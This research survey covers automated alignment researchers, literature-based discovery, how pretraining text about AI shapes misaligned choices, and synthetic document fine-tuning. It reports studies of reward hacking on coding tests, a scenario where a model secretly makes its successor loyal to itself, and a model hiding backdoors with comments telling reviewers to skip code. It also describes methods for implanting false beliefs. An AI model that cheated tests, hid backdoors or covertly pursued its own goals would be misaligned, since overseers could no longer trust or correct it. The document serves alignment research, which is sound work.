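An idea missing from both the public alignment literature and the laboratories' private records may still be in an AAR's training data, perhaps in a law journal or an ecology textbook. Even by the generous 2026 estimate, the alignment corpus would make up only 0.06% of a 500-billion-token training set.

The argument for optimism has three premises: pretraining covers nearly every discipline, some of those disciplines contain ideas useful for alignment that alignment writers have missed, and a model that has read both literatures can connect them. If all three are true, an AAR could overcome some of the field's blind spots without any new data.

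The safest of these assumptions is that the training data has broad coverage, although developers don't publish their data mixtures, and a lot of scholarship is in books or behind paywalls. It's harder to show that published work contains useful ideas that nobody has connected, and the classic evidence for this comes from medicine.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. He was not a physician and ran no experiment. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a search tool for biomedical researchers, describes his steps. A few reports on Raynaud's patients mentioned unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. Swanson searched the literature on these blood properties for titles that didn't mention Raynaud's,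 and found that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.

One literature linked fish oil to the state of the blood, another linked the state of the blood to Raynaud's, and no article linked fish oil to Raynaud's. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge" because each half of the argument was in print, but the researchers on each side were unaware of the other. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) reports that he found a similar link between magnesium and migraine.

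The fish oil link was unusually easy to check. Blood viscosity is a physical quantity, and the literature reported that it was higher in patients and lower after fish oil. Anyone could search a database to see whether a paper had already linked fish oil to the disease. Doctors could also test the hypothesis by safely giving patients fish oil and timing the outcome with a stopwatch.

Doctors in Albany gave 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), they report that the median time before an attack rose from 31 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks of fish oil. Among patients with the primary form, which has no underlying disease, the doctors could no longer induce an attack in five of 11 on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients with the secondary form did not benefit.

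In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) presented an early report of this trial as support for his method. It does support the method, but it is only one small trial, and few people followed it up. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, Wren (2004) found only five papers on the link. Three were about text mining, one was the Albany trial, and the fifth found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease.

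Accounts also differ on how much Swanson suspected in advance. *EpiphaNet* describes an open search, which starts from a disease and looks for anything with a hidden link to it. Wren says Swanson didn't work this way in these cases, which would mean he began with two things he suspected were linked and looked for the terms joining them. The second task would be much easier for an AAR, because somebody has already picked the pair.

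### Ideas that alignment took from economics

Alignment researchers have borrowed from other fields before. Economists have long studied incomplete contracts, which can't specify what the parties should do in every circumstance and so depend on courts and shared norms to fill the gaps. In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that a reward function is a contract of this kind between a designer and an AI system.

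Principal–agent theory is about how to motivate someone whose work you can't fully observe. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an employer pays for the part of a job that is easy to measure, a worker may neglect the rest. For example, a teacher paid by test scores may stop teaching anything that isn't on the test. A model rewarded for passing a coding benchmark's tests is in a similar position. Alignment researchers also often cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. It began as an observation about British monetary policy in the 1970s.

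These cases show that other fields have had ideas that alignment researchers needed, but they don't show how many such ideas remain. The separation between safety and ethics research suggests that some may be in closely related fields.

It is unclear whether a model would have made these connections unprompted. Asking a current model proves little, because its training data contains the papers that made them. Bekhuis recommends testing literature-mining systems on text up to a cutoff date, to see whether they recover later findings. For incomplete contracts, a researcher could train a model on text from before 2018, describe to it in non-economic terms the difficulty of writing a reward function, and count how many of a few hundred answers mention contracts. Nobody seems to have done this for an alignment idea.

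Such a model would probably mention principal–agent theory, because the two fields already share terms such as agent, incentive and reward. Incomplete contracts are a less obvious match, since the parties are usually people or firms who can go to court. Naming the right theory would also be only part of the work. The 2018 argument was useful because it then raised the question of what could play the part of courts and norms for an AI system.

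A related test could build on *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026), which collects citations where a paper borrowed an idea from another topic and tests whether a search system can find the source from a description of the problem alone. One example is the problem behind the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, now a standard way to generate images. A version for alignment could use the economics cases above.

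### Why breadth can go unused

A language model's answer depends heavily on which texts the request resembles. An AAR's briefing is written in the language of alignment and machine-learning papers. If it asks for "a method to reduce reward hacking in a language model", the AAR will probably suggest methods from those papers, because that phrase appears mostly in them. Asking how an employer should pay a worker who can influence the measure of their own performance raises a similar problem, but is far more likely to bring up economics.

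Search tools can narrow the material further. The agent in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) collected up to 120 papers on a topic before proposing any ideas. It ranked them partly by direct relevance to the topic, which would put a paper on contract law near the bottom. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* shows that in existing benchmarks for scientific search, queries and their correct answers come from a narrow region of science, so tuning a tool on them does little to teach it to search elsewhere. Kulikowski (2026), in *Same Problem, Different Field*, tries to get around differences in vocabulary between fields by removing a field's own terms from the description of a problem before looking for a match.

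A system that looks further will find far too many connections. Wren built a network of 112,805 genes, diseases, drugs and other items from nearly 13 million medical records. Only 0.17% of the about 6.4 billion possible pairs appeared together in a record. But a term like "blood" is linked to so many others that almost any item connects to most of the network through an intermediate. When Wren ranked Raynaud's possible partners by the number of links they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th, and it came 1,512th by a measure that favours more specific links.

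At 17 weeks per trial, someone testing the first list from the top, one item at a time, would take more than 300 years to reach fish oil. An AAR on the sycophancy task could test as many ideas in about three weeks on one GPU, at half an hour each. This advantage applies only to ideas that somebody has already turned into a training method. The analogy "a reward function is an incomplete contract" doesn't specify a loss function, so an AAR would have to invent one. If the result scored badly, the AAR could not easily tell whether the problem was the analogy or the loss function it had chosen to represent it. The blood viscosity link didn't need this step because it already included the treatment to test, fish oil.

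### Why do models that know so much connect so little?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of this problem with AI researchers. He said that models had memorised an enormous amount of human knowledge but had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered this much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes him and adds a reply from the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked for them, but by 2025 he was less sure.

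One possible answer is that training adjusts a model's weights to predict the text without giving the model a chance to think about it. As a remark that Willison posted in December 2024 put it, "Only at inference is there space for serendipitous inspiration". On this view, a model trained on both literatures differs from a researcher who has read both, because the researcher may have paused while reading the second to think about the first.

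The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, suggests two missing faculties. A deployed model's weights are frozen, so it can't learn from its own thoughts. It also works only when someone gives it a task, whereas people keep thinking in the background and sometimes have an idea about something they weren't working on. To illustrate a remedy, Gwern describes a loop:

1. Pick two concepts at random from memory.
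2. Have a model look for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Have a critic score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Save the good ones to memory, where they can form new pairs.

Most pairs would produce nothing useful. Gwern calls the cost of trying them the "daydreaming tax" and roughly estimates that it could be as high as 20 times the cost of ordinary use. Few users would pay that for an occasional insight, though a laboratory might. Drawing only pairs that seem relevant to the task would cost less, but it could miss the most valuable connections, which may be the ones that look irrelevant.

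The software engineer Sean Goedecke had already been trying to build something similar. He found that just giving a model two ideas and asking for connections worked poorly, and that concrete connections were hard to get. His experience was informal and was with models from 2025 or earlier.

The critic is probably the weakest part of the loop for alignment research. Gwern relies on the fact that a good idea, like a pun, is often easier to recognise than to come up with. The evidence is less encouraging for research proposals. When Si and colleagues asked models to separate the best-rated proposals from the worst-rated, the most accurate model agreed with human reviewers 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human reviewers agreed with each other only 56.1% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a critic can't learn much from reviewers who disagree this often.

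Chen and colleagues' AARs have some of what Gwern found missing, because their memory files and shared forum let them learn from experiments without weight updates. But all their work is aimed at one leaderboard, so they have no reason to explore possible links between seemingly unrelated subjects, such as sycophancy and contract law.

### How good the ideas turn out to be

The 2024 study by Si and colleagues was the first large blinded comparison of research ideas from a model and from experts. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each on one of seven topics, including safety and bias. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and 79 experts scored them without knowing their source.

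The AI proposals scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ones, a statistically significant difference. The humans may not have submitted their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct, even though it was instructed not to repeat itself.

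Si and colleagues then tested whether the ideas worked. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an AI idea or a human one. Each spent about 100 hours on experiments and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. The average scores out of 10 changed as follows:

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
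| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Their final scores were also lower on every measure, but with only 43 projects this difference was not statistically significant. The model is now old, so the result is weak evidence about how good a current AAR's ideas are. But it is a reason to distrust any measure of novelty based only on the proposal, including the novelty scores that Claude models gave the AARs' methods. An analogy from a distant field is especially likely to impress reviewers who don't know that field.

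A newer study, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026), seems at first to contradict the complaint that models make too few connections between separate lines of work. Chen, Zhao and Cohan identified four to eight earlier works behind each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then classified the models' ideas and those in the human papers. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The models' reasons for doing a study were also less varied, with an evenness of 0.55 to 0.76, compared with 0.93 for people.

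These bridges, however, join closely related papers that someone had already selected and put together in the prompt. The prompt also asked for gaps across the papers, which encourages bridging, while the human researchers had no such instruction. The study shows that a model readily connects papers it is given, but not that it can find the second literature itself, as Swanson did.

### Transfer between neighbouring fields

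*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) tests more directly whether training on one science helps with another. The experimenters trained models on facts about gene regulation and varied the "monofact rate", the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. They measured how well the models made discoveries about materials. When the training also included data on materials, a higher monofact rate in the gene data tended to improve discovery, and the best of these models slightly outperformed one trained for materials alone. Without the materials data, the models made far fewer discoveries and the rate no longer mattered.

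This fits the optimistic argument fairly well, since an AAR is trained on both alignment writing and everything else. But the experiment concerns a general ability to discover things, and it didn't require applying any particular idea from genetics to materials. Showing that ideas transfer in this way would need a further control. *Read, Grep, and Synthesize* (2026) points out that borrowing across fields had not been compared with showing a model more varied material. Any unfamiliar paper might push a model away from its usual proposals, so an AAR that improves after reading economics should be compared with one that read an equally varied set of machine-learning papers.

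The AARs did make one small transfer of their own. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones. During a sycophancy run, an AAR added an entry to the shared survey on two recent continual-learning methods and explained how to use them on its own task. Chen and colleagues print an abridged version. Each training example pairs a clean question with the same question under pressure from a user. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the clean version, while the model in training, the student, answers the pressured one. At each token of the student's answer, training reduces

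KL = Σ_v p_student(v | pressured) × log [ p_student(v | pressured) / p_teacher(v | clean) ]

where v runs over the possible next tokens. The sum is large when the student favours tokens that the teacher finds unlikely, so the student learns to answer under pressure as the original model would without it. The AAR also proposed mixing in some pairs where both models see the clean question, to protect the student's general abilities.

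The transfer has the same structure as Swanson's. Work on continual learning linked the method (A) to less drift from the original model (B), and the AAR could connect this to a problem with its sycophancy methods (C), which was that drift reduced the model's general ability and could disqualify them. It could also test the idea in half an hour. But continual learning and sycophancy research both belong to machine learning and share most of their vocabulary, and nearly all the sycophancy methods already trained the model on its own outputs. The borrowed idea made that training change the model less, but it still treated sycophancy as a habit to train away.

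## What survives of pretraining after later training

A model goes through post-training before it works as an automated alignment researcher (AAR). Post-training could erase the framings the model learned in pretraining, whether from alignment forums or economics textbooks, or it could barely change them. Researchers have measured only how post-training affects models' behavior, and they disagree about how much of what models learned in pretraining remains.

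### Why a small fine-tuning set might not hold

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a fine-tuned model tends to slip back towards what it learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity. Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. A model that gives a token the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so the code for a whole text has length

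L = −Σ_k log₂ p(x_k | x_0, …, x_{k−1})

Training minimises this same sum, so the model that predicts a text best also compresses it best.

No model has enough parameters to store every detail of its data. Ji and colleagues picture each dataset as a branching tree of token sequences, and assume that a model can learn the exact probabilities only down to a certain depth. When one model has to compress several datasets, the probability of each branch is an average weighted by size:

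p(branch) = Σ_i |D_i| p_i(branch) / Σ_i |D_i|

where |D_i| is the size of dataset i. A fine-tuning set a thousandth the size of the pretraining set therefore barely changes the average.

Their main theorem covers a large pretraining set D₁, a small alignment set D₂ and a little new data that arrives afterwards. The new data makes the model fit both older sets less well, but at different rates:

rate of worsening on D₂ ≈ k × rate of worsening on D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

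This holds up to a constant factor. With 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 4 billion of fine-tuning, k, the ratio between them, is 125. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining dataset to a stiff spring and the fine-tuning dataset to a weak one joined end to end with it. The same pull stretches the weak spring much further.

The theorem assumes that the probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences account for most of the total. Ji and colleagues call this their main theoretical limitation, and they don't know how much training data a model needs before elasticity appears. A bigger problem is that the theorem describes a model that fits all the datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. Developers usually fine-tune on new data alone, and nothing forces the model to keep compressing the web text it saw earlier.

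Even if size were all that mattered, the theory would give little reason to expect alignment writing in particular to survive. A fine-tuning set of 4 billion tokens is about 45 times as large as the 2022 census of alignment writing, so the alignment corpus would resist change only weakly. If alignment writing does survive, the more likely reason is that fine-tuning sets consist mostly of maths, code and chat, which don't contradict it.

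### Experiments on reversion

To test whether models resist fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models on three datasets and saved three checkpoints from each run. They collected the checkpoints' answers to new prompts, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by margins of 0.0002 to 0.096. But the two directions use different texts, so the lower loss may only mean that an earlier checkpoint's answers are easier to predict.

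Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of negative reviews or unsafe replies. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the second round of training began, and ended up lower. The fall then levelled off, which they interpret as the model nearing its pretraining behaviour. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

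This is good evidence that a little fine-tuning can undo much of a model's earlier training. It is weaker evidence that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, because the bad examples were training them to behave worse anyway. A fairer test of elasticity would use further training unrelated to the behaviour in question, as one test in the alignment pretraining study did.

### Training models on text about AI

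The alignment pretraining study grew out of a worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, which Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). His example was blog posts saying that powerful models will probably have bad goals. In the Alignment Forum discussion of his post, one commenter proposed fine-tuning a small model on Yudkowsky's writing to see whether it became more misaligned. Someone replied that similar evidence already existed and asked for a harder test of whether the effect stayed strong when such text was scattered through the pretraining data. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner said the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

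Tice and colleagues compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary, unfiltered text and another on text from which they had removed most material about AI, using a blocklist. They trained the other two on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems took the misaligned option in one model's documents and the aligned option in the other's. Some of these documents were science fiction, and others imitated research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters.

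The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the scenarios from AI safety articles and podcasts and the other 1,503 from AI safety textbook chapters. The synthetic documents covered only the scenarios from articles and podcasts, so the textbook scenarios show whether an effect spreads beyond what the documents covered.

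All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns are for post-trained models given a prompt that describes them as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Training text | Base, articles | Base, textbooks | Post-trained, articles | Post-trained, textbooks |
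| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Added misaligned documents | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Added aligned documents | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

The effect of the aligned documents mostly survived post-training. On the article questions, the gap with the unfiltered model narrowed from 36 percentage points to about 24. Without the assistant prompt, the rates after post-training were 13% for the aligned-document model and 35% for the unfiltered model. Post-training made the aligned-document model slightly worse in that setting. Tice and colleagues attribute this to safety data that covered toxicity and dangerous requests instead of deception and power seeking.

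The effect of the misaligned documents is harder to explain. They raised the rate on article questions by only six points and had no effect on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the unfiltered model on both sets. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour represents that behaviour more clearly, which makes the behaviour easier for post-training to suppress.

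Random guessing would score 50% on these questions, so the unfiltered base model's 45% may reflect confusion more than bad intentions. That model also had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position, and averaging over both orders pushes such a model towards 50%. A model trained on thousands of documents about these dilemmas, whichever way they end, may at least recognise which option is bad. This would fit the odd result for the misaligned documents, though Tice and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

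For an AAR, the filtered model is the most relevant because it shows the effect of text that people wrote. Tice and colleagues developed their blocklist partly on LessWrong articles and the dataset from the 2022 census, and it caught all 230 examples of misalignment discussion in their sample. Removing the text it flagged lowered the rate by 14 points in the base model. After post-training, the difference was 4 to 10 points, depending on the system prompt. But the words that most often triggered the filter were technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks", so the alignment corpus may account for only part of even this smaller difference.

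Each condition had a single training run, at a cost of about $35,000. The results are averages over eight ways of wording and ordering each question, which can't show how much two runs on the same data would differ. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 24 points, but it might explain a gap of four.

### When the text arrives

Tice and colleagues also trained versions that saw the synthetic documents only late. In the midtraining versions, about 500 million tokens of them appeared during the last 50 billion tokens of training. Other versions got the same amount in an extra billion tokens after midtraining. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the article questions, with the assistant prompt after post-training:

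| When the documents appeared | Aligned documents, base | Aligned documents, post-trained | Misaligned documents, base | Misaligned documents, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throughout | 9 | 9 | 51 | 21 |
| Midtraining only | 6 | 14 | 67 | 42 |
| Final billion tokens | 1 | 9 | 74 | 43 |

Documents added late in training changed the base models more than documents spread throughout training, even though they had less than a tenth as many tokens. Dataset size alone can't explain this. After post-training, aligned documents added only at the very end of training worked about as well as those spread throughout it, at least with this prompt.

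The effect of misaligned documents also depended on timing. When they came late, they raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices on the textbook questions from 40% to 60% or more, and the post-trained models stayed worse than the unfiltered one. So the evidence for Turner's hypothesis is fairly good for text that a model reads near the end of its base training and poor for text spread throughout. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. In the model that had read misaligned documents all along, the rate of misaligned choices even fell substantially during the first part of midtraining, although the model was still reading those documents as often as before.

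These late versions weaken the objection that the alignment corpus is too small to matter, because they used 500 million tokens, less than twice the rough 2026 estimate of the corpus's size.

The kind of text may matter more than the amount. The synthetic documents included an average of about 2,800 for each article question in each direction, which is far more concentrated than anything on a forum. Tice and colleagues also tried 880 million tokens of classic fiction with kind AI characters added, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These stories had much less effect than the targeted documents. The researchers suspect that too much of the stories' text was plot and scenery, or that the targeted documents worked better because they resembled the test. If the first explanation is right, essays that argue directly about AI should shape a model more than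 novels do, and the alignment corpus consists largely of such essays and papers.

### Does post-training swamp the prior?

Several researchers doubt that any of this matters much in a finished product, and they make their case in the comments on nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025). *The void* describes the AI assistant as an underspecified character that writing about AI helps to fill in. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who comments as "evhub", agreed with most of the essay, but not with the idea that discussing future alignment problems helps to bring them about. He wrote that such discussion affects a base model's priors, but that these "get massively swamped by post-training", and that developers are applying more post-training all the time.

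Hubinger illustrated this with a model that could adopt either a good persona or a bad one. He supposed that more discussion of alignment problems shifts their relative weight by a couple of bits, where one bit doubles the odds. In Bayesian terms,

log₂(odds of bad, after) = log₂(odds of bad, before) + log₂[ P(training signal | bad) / P(training signal | good) ]

Suppose the discussion moves the odds of the bad persona from 1:1 to 4:1, which is two bits, and post-training then contributes 20 bits the other way. The two bits survive, but nobody would notice their effect, because the final odds are about four in a million instead of one in a million.

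This depends on post-training being able to tell the personas apart. If the bad persona would behave well throughout training, the last term is zero and the prior survives in full. Vivek Hebbar also objected that real training may be far from Bayesian. He thought Hubinger's point reduced the worry by about a factor of two at best, and asked for research on how well early biases withstand later training. Another commenter, janus, argued that training against an unwanted influence may teach a model to hide it. For example, a model penalised for mentioning Sydney, the erratic persona of an early Bing chatbot, could learn to stop mentioning Sydney but still remember it.

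The alignment pretraining study lets us roughly quantify this dispute. Among the base models, the odds of a misaligned choice were about eight times higher for the one trained on unfiltered text than for the one trained with aligned documents, a difference of three bits. After post-training with the assistant prompt, the difference was 2.3 bits. But post-training had shifted the unfiltered model by only about 0.7 bits, far less than the many orders of magnitude Hubinger had in mind. The study shows that a prior survived weak post-training that was mostly about other things. Tice and colleagues concede that they left out reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and other methods now common at frontier laboratories.

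Some of their other results support Hubinger's view. The four base models differed on tests of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and post-training removed most of these differences. When the experimenters fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four became broadly misaligned, regardless of their pretraining data. Sam Marks had similarly argued in the discussion of the essay that a good prior won't help much if developers accidentally reward bad behaviour later, for instance when a model passes coding tests by hard-coding the answers.

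OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size trained without these aligned documents, made misaligned choices 8% of the time with the assistant prompt, slightly less often than the best of the four models in the main comparison. OLMo-3 7B did so 13% of the time. Both were also pretrained differently from those four models, so the results can't be attributed to post-training alone, but a developer evidently doesn't need special documents to reach a low rate on this test.

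Tice and colleagues ran the neutral test that Ji and colleagues lacked. They trained the finished models further on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. If post-training had only covered up the old behaviour, the model trained on misaligned documents should have drifted from its low rate back towards 51%. It stayed near its post-training level, as did the other models. This counts against elasticity, at least for this kind of further training, and Hubinger's opponents can cite it. It also means the benefit of the aligned documents lasted through two rounds of later training.

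The two sides are partly talking about different models. Supporters of pretraining can claim that pretraining text makes a lasting difference when later training is light or aimed at other behaviours. Sceptics can reply that nobody has shown such a difference surviving post-training that is done at the scale of a frontier laboratory or aimed directly at the behaviour.

### From conduct to research framings

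An AAR has had far more post-training than these 6.9-billion-parameter models, so Hubinger's argument applies fairly strongly to its behavior. It is less clear that the argument applies to how an AAR frames research problems, because none of these experiments measured that. Ji and colleagues scored the tone and safety of replies, and Tice and colleagues scored which of two actions a model picked. A model could choose the honest option every time whether it treats sycophancy as a bad habit or as a reaction to a stray cue.

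Whether post-training changes a framing should depend on whether it rewards that framing more than others. Training an assistant to be honest gives a strong signal against a dishonest persona but little evidence about what causes sycophancy. Training on coding tasks rewards programs that run, and an experiment can run even if it is based on a poor diagnosis. When training doesn't reward one framing over another, the last term in the Bayesian formula would be close to zero, and the model would keep whatever weights it gave the framings during pretraining.

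Post-training could also strengthen a framing inherited from pretraining. If developers rewarded a model for its results on tasks like those in the AAR study, where the evaluator accepts only trained weights, the reward would favour treating every failure as something to train away. This tendency would look like it had survived from pretraining even if the alignment literature had contributed nothing to it. Researchers couldn't tell the two explanations apart from the finished model's scores, but they might by comparing its research proposals with the base model's.

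Tice and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could ask the filtered and unfiltered versions why a chatbot gives in to its users, and count how often each diagnosis comes up. The answers would be crude, since even after post-training both versions solve only about 35% of the problems on a school maths test.

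## Whether training can install a different framing

Developers can try to change the framings a model picks up from the web by writing new text and training the model on it, or by rewarding the model for successful research. Researchers have tested the first approach mostly on false claims, because a model that believes a newly invented one almost certainly learned it from the new text.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

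To make a model believe something, a developer can train it on documents from an imaginary world where that thing is true. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025) describes the steps. The developer starts with a detailed description of that world. In one of the paper's examples, bakers set the oven to 450°F instead of 350°F and put frozen butter in the batter. A language model summarises the description as a list of key facts, lists types of document that might mention each fact, plans several documents of each type, then writes and revises them. The documents treat these facts as common knowledge. The developer then trains the target model to predict their text, as in pretraining.

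Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 such documents and tested its belief in four ways. In the hardest test, the model saw descriptions of both the true and the false world and had to say which was more likely. The model accepted many false news events but often rejected claims that contradict basic knowledge. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve a physics problem, but it recognised the law as false when it saw both versions.

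They also taught a model that human reviewers always skip code below a comment telling them to ignore it. On the hardest test, the model almost always judged this claim false. Yet when they instructed it to hide backdoors in code, it sometimes added such comments. An AAR could likewise use a framing it would reject if asked directly, so its stated opinion of a framing is a poor guide to whether the training worked.

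### How deep an implanted belief goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured the depth of a belief in three ways:

- Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks only distantly related to it. A model that believes in 450°F ovens should expect them to wear out sooner when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness is whether the belief survives a challenge, such as four rounds of debate with another model or a warning that recent training taught it something false.
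- The third measure looks at internal representations. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, tries to tell the implanted claim from things the model knows to be true.

The study implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, mostly one at a time. Each claim used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, which cost roughly $80 to generate with one model or $16 with a cheaper one. The strictest probe test used a smaller model trained on 20 false and 20 true claims at once.

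| Kind of false claim | Example | Survived challenges? | Passed as true on the strictest probe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Mostly | All |
| Earlier event | A golfer turned down a move to a rival tour | Mostly | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | No |
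| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | No |

The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted fairly well how deeply training would instill the claim (r² was near 0.6 on most measures). Belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Making the documents more varied without changing their number had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved the model's use of the claim in distantly related tasks. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference.

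These results are encouraging for anyone hoping to add a framing that the literature lacks. Training instilled claims about recent events most successfully, presumably because nothing in the model's earlier training data contradicted them, and a framing that nobody has written about would have the same advantage. However, the experimenters chose surprising true events for this category, so the false versions often seemed plausible to the model from the start.

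### From facts to framings

Slocum and colleagues note that they tested isolated facts, while many uses would need connected systems of belief or views about what ought to happen. A framing is more like those, so it would have to affect many related beliefs.

The evidence is mixed on whether training a model to hold one belief also changes its related beliefs appropriately. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a three-billion-parameter model adjusted related beliefs as expected but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. An eight-billion-parameter model left unrelated beliefs alone more reliably but didn't always adjust the related ones. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training a model on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed its attitude when experimenters asked about those subjects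 directly, but not its behaviour on related tasks. Training on conversations in which speakers stated political views did affect behaviour on a separate task about gender bias. Sample dialogues between researchers might therefore teach a framing better than essays would.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, came closest to testing a framing. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests can become misaligned in other ways. A developer can prevent this by telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect in advance by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tests. They then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect test cases, which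 taught the model to cheat.

Before the reinforcement learning, the model seemed to have adopted the framing. It defended the framing in debate, applied it to related tasks and judged examples of its own cheating more favourably. After the reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than cheating models that had not been trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The documents alone had made the model behave worse in one evaluation, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that evaluation out.

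A second set of documents worked as intended. About 19,000 of them claimed that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences, a connection the original model didn't make. After the model trained on these documents learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it gave reasons based on consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone.

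Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can add a new association more easily than it can break an existing one. That could also explain why, in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which they cite, the benefits of training on documents about aligned AI often disappeared after later training or in more realistic tests. But Jose and Stastny used one model and one training environment, and their two sets of documents differed in more than whether the association was new. If their conclusion holds for research, training on documents could give an AAR a new way to think about sycophancy without stopping it from trying fine-tuning first.

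### An example: alignment as a question about institutions

A laboratory might want its AARs to treat alignment as a question about institutions, asking who sets a system's goals, who can inspect or overrule it, and what each of these people stands to gain. Training the AARs on thousands of documents that declare "alignment is an institutional problem" would mostly teach them to repeat the phrase, so the documents need to show people doing research this way.

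For sycophancy, an incident report might find that a company chose between versions of its chatbot by user ratings, that users rated agreement highly, and that nobody outside the product team could block a release. A research paper could compare two rating schemes and track how much sycophancy returned over several releases. A referee could reject a new fine-tuning method because the company would keep selecting for flattery. Grant applications, textbook exercises and meeting minutes would apply the same approach to other failures without arguing for it.

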